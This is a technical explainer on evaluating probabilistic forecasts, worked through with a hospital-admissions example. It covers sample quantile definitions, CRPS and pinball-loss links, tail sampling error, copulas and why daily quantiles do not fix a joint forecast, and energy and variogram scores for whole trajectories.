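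The stricter methods have the opposite problem, because a flexible recalibration also fits noise and so finds some miscalibration even in a perfect forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore prefer a straight line, although it misses errors that a line can't correct. For intervals, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, decompose the interval score with the same kind of order-preserving recalibration that Arnold and colleagues use. They aim to replace the usual coverage check, which they consider weak because it is unconditional. Miscalibration estimates from different methods aren't comparable, so to tell which of two forecasters is better calibrated, an evaluator has to use the same method and the same outcomes for both.

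## Extracting quantiles from an ensemble

To turn an ensemble into a quantile forecast, a forecaster sorts the members and reads off the quantiles. This requires choosing a definition of a quantile, and the result carries sampling error. The sorted members, or order statistics, for the hospital's first day are 86, 89, 95, 96, 98, 99, 103, 107, 111 and 119. Nine of the ten are at or below 111, so 111 could be the 0.9 quantile, but the same is true of 115 or any other number between 111 and 119.

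### Which level belongs to which member

Most software assigns a quantile level to each sorted member and interpolates between neighbours. R Project's *Sample Quantiles*, a documentation page for the statistical language R, lists nine definitions that Hyndman and Fan compared in 1996. R's default gives the i-th lowest of M members the level (i − 1)/(M − 1). The software company SAS (2021) notes that Julia and the Python packages NumPy and SciPy share this default, while its own differs. For the ten members above, the 0.9 quantile is 111.8 with R's default and 115 with SAS's.

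The definitions differ because a random member has no fixed level. Its true level, the probability that the next outcome falls at or below it, changes with every draw. All ten members lie below the true quantile at level u with probability u¹⁰, so the true level of the highest member is between 0.74 and 0.995 in 90% of ensembles. This level has a mean of 10/11 (0.91), a median of 0.93 and a most likely value of 1.

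Each of these summaries gives a different quantile definition. The mean gives i/(M + 1), and the most likely value gives R's default. The median gives approximately (i − 1/3)/(M + 1/3), which Hyndman and Fan recommended. The levels (i − 0.5)/M, which are popular among hydrologists, put the highest of ten members at 0.95, between that member's median level and its most likely level.

Makkonen and Pajari (2014), in *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability*, argue that i/(M + 1) is the only correct probability level for the i-th lowest of M members. A new draw from the same distribution falls at or below that member with probability exactly i/(M + 1), by the same argument that makes a rank histogram flat. They also criticise i/M, which gives no chance of exceeding the highest member when the true average chance is 1/(M + 1). For the second-highest member, i/M gives about half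 the true chance of exceedance, however large the ensemble.

Their probability is exact, but it is an average over many ensembles, and a forecaster may want something else to be right on average. When ten random members come from the hospital's normal distribution, three definitions of the 0.9 quantile compare as follows:

| Level of the i-th lowest member | 0.9 quantile of the ten members above | Average over many ensembles | Chance that the outcome is at or below it |
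|---|---|---|---|
| (i − 1)/(M − 1) | 111.8 | 110.6 | 83% |
| (i − 0.5)/M | 115.0 | 112.7 | 87% |
| i/(M + 1) | 118.2 | 114.9 | 90% |
| True quantile | | 112.8 | 90% |

The levels i/(M + 1) give the right coverage but a value that is about two admissions too high on average. The levels (i − 0.5)/M give almost the right value but too little coverage. R's default gives too low a value and too little coverage. The levels i/(M + 1) are therefore the better choice for a forecaster who needs calibrated intervals from a small ensemble. With fifty members, the choice matters much less, because the three definitions typically differ by less than one admission at this level.

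The choice of quantile definition matters most for extreme levels and small ensembles. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a machine-learning weather model with a physics-based one that has only four members. Under R's default definition, the 0.95 quantile of four members lies 85% of the way from the third-lowest to the highest. The paper therefore treats the four-member pinball loss at that level as a secondary check.

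### The levels implied by the CRPS

The ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) implies the levels (i − 0.5)/M. To see why, start with one member x at level τ and an outcome y. Twice its pinball loss is

|x − y| + (2τ − 1)(y − x).

Now average this over the sorted members x₁ to x_M, with levels placed symmetrically around 0.5. The terms in y cancel, leaving

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/M) Σ (2τᵢ − 1) xᵢ.

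The first part is the average distance to the outcome, as in the CRPS, and the second is a credit for spread. If τᵢ = (i − 0.5)/M, then 2τᵢ − 1 equals (2i − M − 1)/M. The i-th lowest member is the higher one in i − 1 pairs and the lower one in M − i pairs, so the distances between all ordered pairs add up to 2 Σ (2i − M − 1) xᵢ. The credit is therefore that total divided by 2M², the same as in the ordinary CRPS.

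For the three members scored earlier, 90, 100 and 110, the factors 2i − M − 1 are −2, 0 and 2. The credit is (−180 + 220)/9 = 4.44, as before. With an outcome of 104, the doubled pinball losses at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 therefore average 3.56, which is the ordinary CRPS.

Other levels change only the divisor in the credit:

| Levels | For three members | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i − 1)/(M − 1) | 0, 1/2, 1 | 2M(M − 1) | 1.33, the fair CRPS |
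| (i − 0.5)/M | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 2M² | 3.56, the ordinary CRPS |
| i/(M + 1) | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 2M(M + 1) | 4.67 |

*Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026) uses the last of these, levels i/(M + 1), to compute the CRPS for both its own simulated draws and raw forecast ensembles. These levels roughly double the usual penalty for having few members. In the hospital example, a perfect system with ten random members has an expected score of 6.67, compared with 6.21 under the ordinary CRPS and 5.64 for the full distribution. The penalty is negligible with thousands of draws, so comparing a large set of draws with a small raw ensemble favours the large set.

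The link to pinball losses also shows which members are best to issue. Each pinball loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile for its level, so the ensemble with the lowest expected CRPS consists of the quantiles at levels (i − 0.5)/M. Zamo and Naveau credit this result to Bröcker. For the hospital's distribution, the best three members are 90.3, 100 and 109.7.

But those members don't produce a flat rank histogram. On average, one sixth of outcomes fall below 90.3, a third in each of the two middle bins and one sixth above 109.7. This dome shape normally suggests that the members are too far apart. For a flat histogram, a quarter of outcomes must fall in each bin, so the members would have to be the quartiles, 93.3, 100 and 106.7. Their expected CRPS is 6.15, compared with 5.99 for the members that minimise it. No fixed set of three members can achieve both the lowest expected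 CRPS and a flat histogram. An evaluator who knows that the members are quantiles should compare each bin with the share of outcomes implied by the quantile levels, not with an equal share.

### Random members and quantile members

Zamo and Naveau tested how well the ordinary and fair formulas estimate a distribution's true CRPS from a set of members alone. They simulated forecasts from distributions whose CRPS has an exact formula, mainly the standard normal, and compared random members with members placed at known quantiles.

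With random members, neither formula was accurate for a single forecast. Errors of 10% occurred even with several hundred members. Going from 100 members to 300 cut the typical error of the fair score from about 7% to 4%, as expected if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members. Scores averaged over many forecasts were much more accurate, and the fair score needed far fewer members than the ordinary score to come close to the true value.

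When the members were quantiles, the ordinary score was more accurate than the fair score. With the levels (i − 0.5)/M, it was more accurate with a few tens of quantiles than the other combinations of score and levels were with several hundred. The fair score was too low because its spread term assumes independent draws. The levels i/M were also less accurate because they put every member too high. For ten members in the hospital example, the expected ordinary score is 5.68 with the levels (i − 0.5)/M and 5.80 with the levels i/M, and the true value is 5.64.

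Some statistical methods return the nearest available quantile when asked for a level they don't have, so the same value can appear several times. Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles from one such method and received about 100 distinct values on average. When they simulated a method with only 30 available levels, both formulas became inaccurate. Interpolating between the distinct values before using the ordinary score fixed most of the problem. With fewer than about 30 distinct values, they advise against scoring single forecasts and recommend caution even with average scores.

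The choice of formula can change the result of a comparison between forecasting methods. Zamo and Naveau compared two methods of correcting a Canadian wind-speed ensemble, using a year of forecasts for one location in France. One method produced quantiles and the other a fitted distribution with an exact CRPS. With fewer than about 20 quantiles, whether one method looked significantly better depended on the formula, but with more quantiles neither was significantly better.

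Comparing quantile members with random members gives the quantile members an advantage. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member one from ECMWF, and replaces the 200 members with ten of their quantiles to make the sizes equal. In the hospital example, this could make the larger ensemble look about 8% better than an equally good rival. Drawing ten of the 200 members at random would be fairer. The flow-matching paper samples at random in this way, scoring four-member subsets of its 90 members against the four physics-based ones.

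### Sampling error

Whichever definition a forecaster uses, quantiles from a random ensemble are estimates. The share of M independent members that fall below a fixed value has a standard error of √(τ(1 − τ)/M), where τ is the true probability. Dividing by the density f at the quantile converts this into a standard error for the quantile itself:

standard error = √(τ(1 − τ)/M) / f(Q(τ)).

For the hospital's 0.9 quantile, the density is 0.0175 per admission. With fifty members, the standard error is 0.042/0.0175, or about 2.4 admissions. Other levels and ensemble sizes give:

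| Members | Median | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.4 | formula unreliable |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 7,424 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A fifty-member ensemble has too few members near the 0.99 quantile to estimate it reliably. The largest member lies below the true 0.99 quantile with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Most quantile definitions return that member as the estimate, so the estimate is usually too low. It takes about 300 members to have a 95% chance that at least one exceeds the true 0.99 quantile.

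Probabilities of rare events have the same problem. The flow-matching paper calculates that an eight-member ensemble estimates a 5% probability with a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) gives an example in which 10 of 58 members predict extreme heat, a forecast probability of 17%. The standard error of that probability is about 5 percentage points with 58 members and 0.4 with 7,424.

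This error barely affects an average score. Near the true quantile, the expected pinball loss rises with the square of the error, so sampling error adds about τ(1 − τ)/(2M f(Q(τ))) to it. For fifty members at level 0.9, this adds 0.05 to a loss of 1.75, or 3%. Doubling this term and averaging it over all levels gives exactly the CRPS penalty for small ensembles described earlier. But a hospital that sets its bed numbers by the 0.9 quantile faces an error of two or three beds on a typical day.

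For this reason, an average score can stop improving while the tail forecast is still getting better. In the flow-matching paper, the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean levelled off at 20 to 30 members on a set of extreme weather cases, but the pinball loss at level 0.95 kept improving up to the full 90 members. With 90 members, the pinball loss was roughly 60–70% better than that of the four physics-based members, although part of this gain comes from having more members.

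### Remedies for the tails

The simplest remedy is to run more members. Machine-learning weather models have made this much faster, since one 15-day forecast takes about a minute. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) used 7,424 members for each day of that summer. About 6% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, compared with 0.6% for the 7,424-member ensemble. A calibrated ensemble of that size would miss only about 0.03%, so the large ensemble still had errors that more members would not fix.

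Another remedy is to fit a distribution to the members and take the quantile from that. If the hospital's forecaster fits a normal distribution to fifty members, the standard error of the 0.99 quantile is about 2.7 admissions, compared with about 4.6 if the forecaster uses the largest member. Estimating the quantile by counting would take about 190 members to be as precise as the fitted distribution.

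That advantage depends on choosing the right family of distributions. Suppose the true distribution has the same mean and standard deviation but is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Its 0.99 quantile is 126.1, but a normal fit gives 123.3 however many members the ensemble has. At level 0.999, the true quantile is about 146 and the fitted one is 131.

Risser and colleagues tested a fitted distribution on real forecasts. At each location, they took every member's highest temperature of the summer from forecasts made ten days ahead. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, the standard model for maxima, to 58 of these values and estimated the 0.999 quantile. They compared this estimate with the same quantile taken directly from all 7,424 members of the same forecast model.

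The fitted distribution had passed the usual checks of fit, but its quantiles were about 0.25°C too cool on average, and in some places more than 1°C too cool. Their 95% intervals were 2.7°C wide on average but contained the large ensemble's value at only 91.7% of locations. Risser and colleagues conclude that direct sampling is better when a forecaster can run enough members. However, an average error of 0.25°C is small for an extrapolation from 58 values to a one-in-a-thousand level, and the test used only one set of 58 members. For a forecaster who has fifty members and can't run more, the fit is far more useful than the highest member, as long as the forecaster also reports its wide interval.

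Both of these remedies estimate the distribution the members came from, which may itself be wrong. Quantile regression corrects for this by training a model on past ensembles and the outcomes that followed. The model predicts quantiles of the outcome from features such as the ensemble's mean and spread. Zamo and Naveau applied quantile regression forests, which average many decision trees, to wind forecasts from four weather centres. They trained on three years and tested on the fourth, using each year as the test year in turn. At one location, the raw Canadian ensemble had a mean CRPS of 0.70 to 0.75 metres per second in 2011, depending on the formula. The corrected forecasts averaged about 0.47 to 0.48 over the four test years.

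Much of that improvement may come from removing average errors, so the improvement is weak evidence about the tails. Forests of this kind also build their quantiles from past outcomes, so they can't predict a value higher than any in the training data. For a hospital with one year of records, only about four days exceed the 0.99 quantile, too few to learn how that quantile changes from day to day.

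### Are trajectory ensembles always more expressive?

Perez-Diaz and colleagues call trajectory ensembles "strictly most expressive" among the common forecast forms. They argue that an ensemble determines the quantiles at every step without further assumptions, while quantiles do not determine the dependence between steps. The proof uses a theorem that the share of members below each value converges to the true distribution function as the number of members grows.

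The claim therefore holds in the limit of many members. A finite ensemble gives only estimates of the quantiles, and in the tail these can be worse than a modest quantile forecast. For example, reporting the hospital's 0.99 quantile, 123.3, has an expected pinball loss of 0.27, while reporting the highest of ten random members has an expected loss of 0.63. Reporting any fixed number between 113 and 163 would have a lower expected loss than reporting the highest member.

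With fifty members, the expected loss falls to 0.30, and the fixed number would have to be between about 119 and 130 to beat that. So the quantile forecast has to be reasonably accurate to beat fifty members, but it needs hardly any accuracy to beat ten.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that estimating extreme quantiles takes many members, and point out that a user can often generate more when running the model. This works well for a machine-learning model that generates trajectories with little compute, but it doesn't help a user who has received ten members from a physics-based model and cannot run it again. That user can still estimate the chance of two busy days in a row, which a list of quantiles for each day can't provide, but has little information about the worst day in a hundred.

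## Why a set of quantiles does not determine an ensemble

Anyone who has an ensemble can read quantiles off it, with some sampling error. The reverse step needs information that the quantiles don't contain. The argument has four steps:

1. A quantile forecast for several days lists values and their levels for each day taken alone.
2. Many different joint forecasts produce exactly the same lists.
3. Those joint forecasts give different answers to questions a hospital would ask, such as how likely two very busy days in a row are.
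4. A procedure that uses only the lists returns one answer, so it is wrong for at least some of the joint forecasts that fit them.

Each day's quantiles do not specify that day's distribution between the levels or beyond the outermost ones. They also do not specify how values on different days depend on each other. Adding more levels narrows the gaps within each day but gives no information about the dependence between days.

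### Gaps within one day

The hospital's nine deciles fix the distribution function F at nine points. Elsewhere, F can follow any path that never falls. Since 110 admissions lies between the 0.8 quantile (108.4) and the 0.9 quantile (112.8), the chance of more than 110 could be anything from 10% to 20%. The chance of more than 120 could be anything from zero to 10%. The normal distribution gives 15.9% for the first and 2.3% for the second.

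The nine deciles do not determine even the mean. Moving the top tenth of the probability to 1,000 admissions would raise the mean from 100 to 188 without changing any of the deciles.

Forecasters usually fill these gaps with an assumption. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, interpolate linearly between the predicted quantiles and attach exponentially decaying tails. That works well for smooth distributions with one peak, but Yao and colleagues point out that even a few dozen quantiles can poorly describe a distribution with several peaks. Suppose the hospital is equally likely to admit about 80 or about 120 patients, depending on whether a neighbouring emergency department closes, with a standard deviation of 5 around each figure. The chance of 92 to 108 admissions is under 1%, but linear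 interpolation between the deciles, with the median at 100, gives 10%.

A finer list of quantiles helps, since all 99 percentiles give the probability of exceeding any threshold to within one percentage point, but the mean still depends on the tails.

### Sklar's theorem

A copula describes the dependence between days separately from each day's distribution. It is the joint distribution of the days' levels, where a day's level is the probability integral transform of its admissions under that day's forecast, as in the calibration checks. For a calibrated forecast, the levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. The copula determines, for example, how often a day at level 0.9 or above follows another such day.

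Sklar's theorem, which Abe Sklar announced in 1959, guarantees that this separation always works. In words, every joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula that joins them, and any copula can join any set of marginals. In symbols, for two days,

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)),

where F(x₁, x₂) is the probability that the first day's total is at most x₁ and the second day's is at most x₂, F₁ and F₂ are the marginal distribution functions, and C is the copula. If the marginals are continuous, the joint distribution has only one copula. As Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, explain, the set of joint distributions that share given marginals typically has infinitely many members. Daily quantiles, however many levels they include, describe only F₁ and F₂.

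Three copulas are enough to show how much this matters:

- If the days move together, C(u, v) = min(u, v). Both days always have the same level, and statisticians call them comonotonic.
- If the days are independent, C(u, v) = u × v.
- If the days move oppositely, C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). A first day at level 0.3 always goes with a second day at level 0.7, and statisticians call the days countermonotonic.

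For any two levels u and v, the value of every other copula lies between those of the first and last, a result that goes back to Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951.

### The two-day example

The chance that both days exceed 112.8 is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9), where C(0.9, 0.9) is the chance that neither does. C(0.9, 0.9) is 0.9 if the days move together perfectly, 0.81 if they are independent and 0.8 if they move perfectly oppositely, so the chance that both exceed 112.8 is 10%, 1% or 0%.

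The two-day total has a mean of 200 in every case. If the two days are perfectly correlated, the total has a standard deviation of 20 and a 0.9 quantile of 200 + 20 × 1.28 = 225.6. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 14.1 and the 0.9 quantile is 218.1. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, their deviations cancel and the total is always 200.

| | Together | Independent | Oppositely |
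|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 quantile of each day | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 |
| Both days above 112.8 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| At least one day above 112.8 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.9 quantile of the two-day total | 225.6 | 218.1 | 200 |
| Both days between 87.2 and 112.8 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Median of the second day if the first has 120 admissions | 120 | 100 | 80 |

The three cases have the same daily quantiles at every level, not just 0.9. Their daily WIS and CRPS are therefore also the same, and only a score for whole trajectories can distinguish the forecasts.

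Real forecasts usually fall between independence and moving exactly together. If the two days are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both exceed 112.8 is 3.2% and the 0.9 quantile of their total is 222.2.

Separate quantiles also don't determine how different quantities vary together on the same day, such as admissions at two hospitals that might share staff. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) notes that many pretrained forecasting models output quantiles for several series at several times, and that these don't determine a joint distribution across series or across times.

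### Why quantiles don't add up

Quantiles generally don't add across days, although means do whatever the dependence. Adding the 0.9 quantiles from two daily lists, 112.8 + 112.8 = 225.6, gives the 0.9 quantile of the total if the days move together. If the days are independent, the total exceeds 225.6 only 3.5% of the time, because a very busy day seldom follows another.

The sum of the quantiles is not an upper limit on the quantile of the total. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) derives limits on the quantile of a sum when only the marginals are known, and shows that these limits are exact for two quantities. For the hospital, the 0.9 quantile of the total can be as high as 232.9, which is twice the 0.95 quantile of a single day.

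That happens if the busiest tenth of first days is always followed by the busiest tenth of second days, but in reverse order within that tenth. A first day at level 0.91 is followed by a second day at 0.99, and a first day at 0.95 by a second day at 0.95. The total is at least 232.9 whenever both days are in their top tenth, which is 10% of the time. The matching lower limit is 197.5, so the total's 0.9 quantile can even be below its mean. Neither limit comes from days that simply move together or in opposite directions. The daily quantiles can't rule out these couplings, though few hospitals would see anything like them.

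### Nine decile curves are not nine futures

Forecasters often plot deciles over time as nine curves, each joining the values at one level on successive days. The top curve shows a week in which every day reaches its 0.9 quantile. If the days were independent, the chance of a week at least that busy on every day would be one in ten million. Treating the curves as an ensemble of nine possible futures therefore assumes that the days move together. It also gives too little spread on each day, since the nine deciles have a standard deviation of 7.7 instead of 10.

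Quantile curves can't cross, because a higher quantile is never below a lower one, but trajectories often cross. If two members are drawn from the independent forecast, the one that is higher on the first day has a 50% chance of being lower on the second. If the correlation between the two days is 0.5, the chance is one third.

The curves also have almost no variety in timing or shape. Suppose the hospital normally admits 100 patients a day and expects a single surge day with 150 within the next 20 days, with every date equally likely. Each day has only a 5% chance of 150, so all nine deciles are 100 on every day. The nine curves are identical flat lines, although every possible future has a peak of 150. A twenty-member ensemble with the surge on a different day in each member would represent the forecast exactly.

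In a diversified ensemble, the members differ in the ways that the possible futures differ, including when a peak comes, how many there are and how long they last, and in about the right proportions. The decile curves differ mainly in level, so they are not a diversified ensemble. Members that differ more than the outcomes do are as miscalibrated as members that differ too little.

Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, show how much this matters in practice by comparing the two forms using projections from the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which switched from collecting quantiles to trajectories in mid-2022. Five teams supplied 5,920 trajectories of weekly cases or deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, covering up to a year. The researchers reduced these trajectories to a median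 and 22 other quantiles for each week.

The trajectories provided estimates of the number, size and timing of peaks, and of the cumulative total. For example, 10% of trajectories had a higher total than the year before. The weekly quantiles could not provide meaningful estimates of any of these. The trajectories also made it possible to give more weight to members that had matched the data so far, just as 120 admissions on the first day changes the forecast for the second. Weekly quantiles have no members to reweight. However, the reweighted forecasts had a median WIS only 1% better than the unweighted ones.

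Treating a single forecast curve as the known future causes similar trouble. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) fed the median forecast of one series, such as wind speed, into a forecast of another, such as a wind farm's output. In all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, the quantile loss was worse and the 80% intervals had lower coverage than when the model forecast both series directly. For the wind data, the coverage of Google's TimesFM-3 fell from 71.8% to 25.5%.

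Replacing the median curve with 100 sampled trajectories and combining the resulting forecasts brought coverage back up to 72.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because any single path leaves out the uncertainty about wind speed, but it does show that a median curve is a poor substitute for a possible future path.

### Which questions need a joint forecast

Perez-Diaz and colleagues formalize the argument in three propositions. One is their claim, discussed earlier, that trajectory ensembles are the most expressive form. Another is that, for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. The remaining one concerns named families of distributions and applies only within a single step.

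A path-dependent event can have the same probability whether days move together or oppositely, although the proof of the proposition about such events suggests that the two probabilities always differ. For example, the chance that both of the hospital's days fall between 87.2 and 112.8 is 80% in either case. The proposition still holds, because the chance is 64% if the days are independent and 60% if they never both fall outside that range.

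They also sort practical forecasting questions into six tasks and ask which form each one needs. For the hospital, their map looks like this:

| Task | Hospital example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each date | A range for tomorrow's admissions | Daily quantiles |
| Band for a whole period | A range that holds on all seven days | A joint forecast, or wider daily intervals |
| Probability of an event over a period | The week's total exceeds 750 | A joint forecast |
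| Threshold crossing and persistence | When admissions first exceed 110, and for how long | A joint forecast |
| Total over a window | Admissions over a holiday week | Daily means for the expected total, a joint forecast for its distribution |
| Scenarios | Sample weeks for testing a staff rota | A joint forecast |

Perez-Diaz and colleagues are inconsistent about window totals. In their advice on choosing scores, they group totals with the tasks that need only marginals, but in describing the task they note that the quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles. The advice is right only for the expected total, and even that requires the daily means, which the deciles alone don't determine.

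Dependence between days can raise or lower the probability of a threshold event. The chance that admissions exceed 112.8 on at least one day of a week is 10% if the days move together and 52% if they are independent. The chance that they exceed it on four given days in a row is 10% if the days move together and 0.01% if they are independent. A planner who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one crossing during the week and greatly underestimate the chance of a long run.

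### Independence is an assumption too

Drawing each day's admissions separately from its own quantiles assumes the copula u × v, which is as specific an assumption as any other copula. Baron and colleagues call this the naive approach and show that it produces jagged paths, with each step jumping up or down regardless of the one before.

The error grows over longer periods. Suppose the correlation between two of the hospital's days is 0.5 if they are neighbours and halves with each additional day between them. The planner assumes independence and calculates a 0.9 quantile of 734 for the week's total. The correct value is 753, and the total will exceed 734 about 21% of the time instead of 10%.

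Treating days as independent is a good approximation when the forecast errors on different days are unrelated, even if admissions themselves rise and fall together. A weekly pattern that the forecaster knows about is already in the daily medians, so it creates no dependence between the errors. An outbreak that nobody has noticed yet does create dependence, because it raises admissions on several days at once. The daily quantiles don't show whether the errors are related, so any method for building trajectories from them has to get the dependence from another source, such as past forecasts and outcomes.

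### What daily quantiles can still do

Many decisions concern a single date and don't require the dependence between dates. The hospital can decide how many beds to staff tomorrow from tomorrow's 0.9 quantile. The expected sum of daily quantities over several days also depends only on the marginals. In the two-day example, the expected number of days above 112.8 is 0.2 under every copula. If the hospital pays a fixed cost for each day it exceeds capacity, its expected cost doesn't depend on how those days cluster.

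Sherratt and colleagues also found that quantiles lose little information when the aim is to compare models' central estimates. Collecting quantiles also lets teams take part if their models produce only quantiles.

Marginal forecasts also limit the joint probabilities. If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance that both happen is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. Admissions have a 90% chance of exceeding 87.2 on each day, so the chance that they exceed it on both days is between 80% and 90%. That may be precise enough for a decision. The chance that they exceed 112.8 on both days is between 0% and 10%, which is precise enough only if a 10% risk is acceptable.

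The same reasoning gives a band that holds for a whole week, however the days depend on each other. If each of seven daily intervals has a miss probability of 0.2/7, the chance of any miss is at most 20%. For the hospital, the daily interval is then 78.1 to 121.9. If the days moved together perfectly, 87.2 to 112.8 would be enough, so the band is 71% wider than necessary in that case. It also requires quantiles at levels 0.014 and 0.986, which a list of deciles doesn't include.

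The limits are harder to interpret with more than two days. Three days can all move together, but they can't all move opposite to one another. If the second day is the reverse of the first and the third is the reverse of the second, the third moves with the first. Puccetti and Wang note that the lower limit for three or more quantities may not correspond to any single joint distribution, so a planner can't always simulate it as a worst-case scenario.

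### Naming a family of distributions

If we treat a single day's admissions as normal, two quantiles determine their distribution. From the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, the standard deviation is (112.8 − 87.2)/(2 × 1.28) = 10 and the mean is 100. In their proposition about named families, Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that a family with d parameters generally needs at least d well-chosen levels. A median alone, for example, gives no information about the spread. The result is local, so it doesn't exclude a very different set of parameters that fits equally well.

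The choice of distribution family is still an assumption, and the deciles are a weak check on it. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom can match the hospital's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles exactly. Its 0.8 quantile is 108.0, compared with 108.4 for the normal distribution, a difference few forecasters could detect. But its 0.99 quantile is 129.2, compared with 123.3 for the normal.

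Even if the family is right, it determines only each day's distribution. In the two-day example, both days are exactly normal, but the chance that both exceed 112.8 can still be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If the days are also assumed to be jointly normal, only their correlation is unknown, but the daily quantiles are consistent with any correlation from −1 to 1. The days can also be normal without being jointly normal, as in the contrived coupling that raises the 0.9 quantile of the total to 232.9, where the total is not normal.

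The hospital could instead ask the forecaster for a separate list of quantiles for the two-day total. That list answers questions about the total directly, but it has the same gaps between its levels and in its tails. Even if the hospital knew the full distributions of the total and of each day, it could calculate the correlation between the days but not their whole joint distribution, so it still couldn't answer questions about peaks or runs of busy days. Sherratt and colleagues make the same point about collecting quantiles of cumulative cases. Each new question needs its own list, and the hospital has to think of the question before the forecaster discards the trajectories.

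## Scoring whole trajectories: energy and variogram scores

The scores covered so far judge one quantity at a time. To score a forecast of several days, evaluators usually compute the pinball loss, WIS or CRPS for each day and average the results:

mean score = (1/H) × Σ S(Fₜ, yₜ),

where H is the number of days, Fₜ is the marginal forecast for day t and yₜ is that day's outcome. The copula doesn't appear in this formula. Two joint forecasts with the same marginals therefore get the same mean score whatever happens, and weighting the days differently doesn't change this. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) makes the same point about the CRPS averaged over locations.

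Suppose 108 patients arrive on the hospital's first day and 110 on the second. The mean WIS over the nine deciles is 5.9 and the mean CRPS is 5.4, whether the forecaster expects arrivals on the two days to be positively correlated, independent or negatively correlated. A forecaster judged on these averages has no incentive to get the dependence between days right. To assess that dependence, evaluators need a joint score, which compares whole trajectories.

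### The energy score

The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced in 2007, is the CRPS with distances between vectors instead of distances between numbers:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the observed trajectory, X and X′ are independent trajectories drawn from the forecast F, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. If an ensemble member forecasts 105 and then 106, and the observed values are 108 and then 110, the member is off by 3 on the first day and 4 on the second, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. For a single day, the formula reduces to the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for joint distributions with a finite mean distance, so a forecast with the wrong dependence between days has a worse expected score even if every marginal is right.

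For an ensemble of M trajectories, scoringrules gives two versions, which differ only in the divisor, as they do for the CRPS:

ordinary ES = (1/M) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

fair ES = (1/M) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

For example, an ensemble might have three members: 105 then 106, 113 then 98, and 100 then 125. Their distances from the outcome are 5, 13 and 17, which average 11.67. The distances between members are 11.3, 19.6 and 30.0, which add up to 60.9, or 121.9 counting each pair in both orders. The ordinary score subtracts a spread credit of 121.9/18 = 6.77 from the average distance to the outcome, giving 4.90. The fair score subtracts 121.9/12 = 10.15, giving 1.51.

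The ordinary energy score has the same penalty for small ensembles as the CRPS. For a perfect system, the penalty is 10% with ten independent members and 2% with fifty. It matters more for trajectories than for single days, because errors in the dependence between days often change the energy score by less than the penalty does.

Organisers who collect samples can use the energy score directly. For example, the SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub specifies it for forecasts of variant shares, according to *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026).

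### The variogram score

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 because they wanted a score that responds more strongly to dependence. It compares how far apart two days were with how far apart the forecast expected them to be:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ × (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of days, wᵢⱼ is the weight of a pair and p is a power, usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The name comes from the variogram, a tool that geostatisticians use to describe how much values at two places differ.

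The hospital has only one pair of days, so the score is a single squared difference. With p = 0.5, the observed term is √|108 − 110| = √2 = 1.41. The expected term depends on the copula:

- If the days move together, the forecast difference is always zero, so the score is (1.41 − 0)² = 2.0.
- If the days are independent, the difference is normal with a standard deviation of 14.1. The average square root of its size is 3.09, and the score is (1.41 − 3.09)² = 2.8.
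- If the days move oppositely, the difference has a standard deviation of 20 and the average square root is 3.68, so the score is (1.41 − 3.68)² = 5.1.

For an ensemble, the evaluator replaces the expected term with an average over the members. The three members above have differences of 1, 15 and 25, whose square roots average 3.29, so the score is 3.5.

| Outcome: 108, then 110 | Together | Independent | Oppositely |
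|---|---|---|---|
| Mean daily CRPS | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Energy score | 7.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

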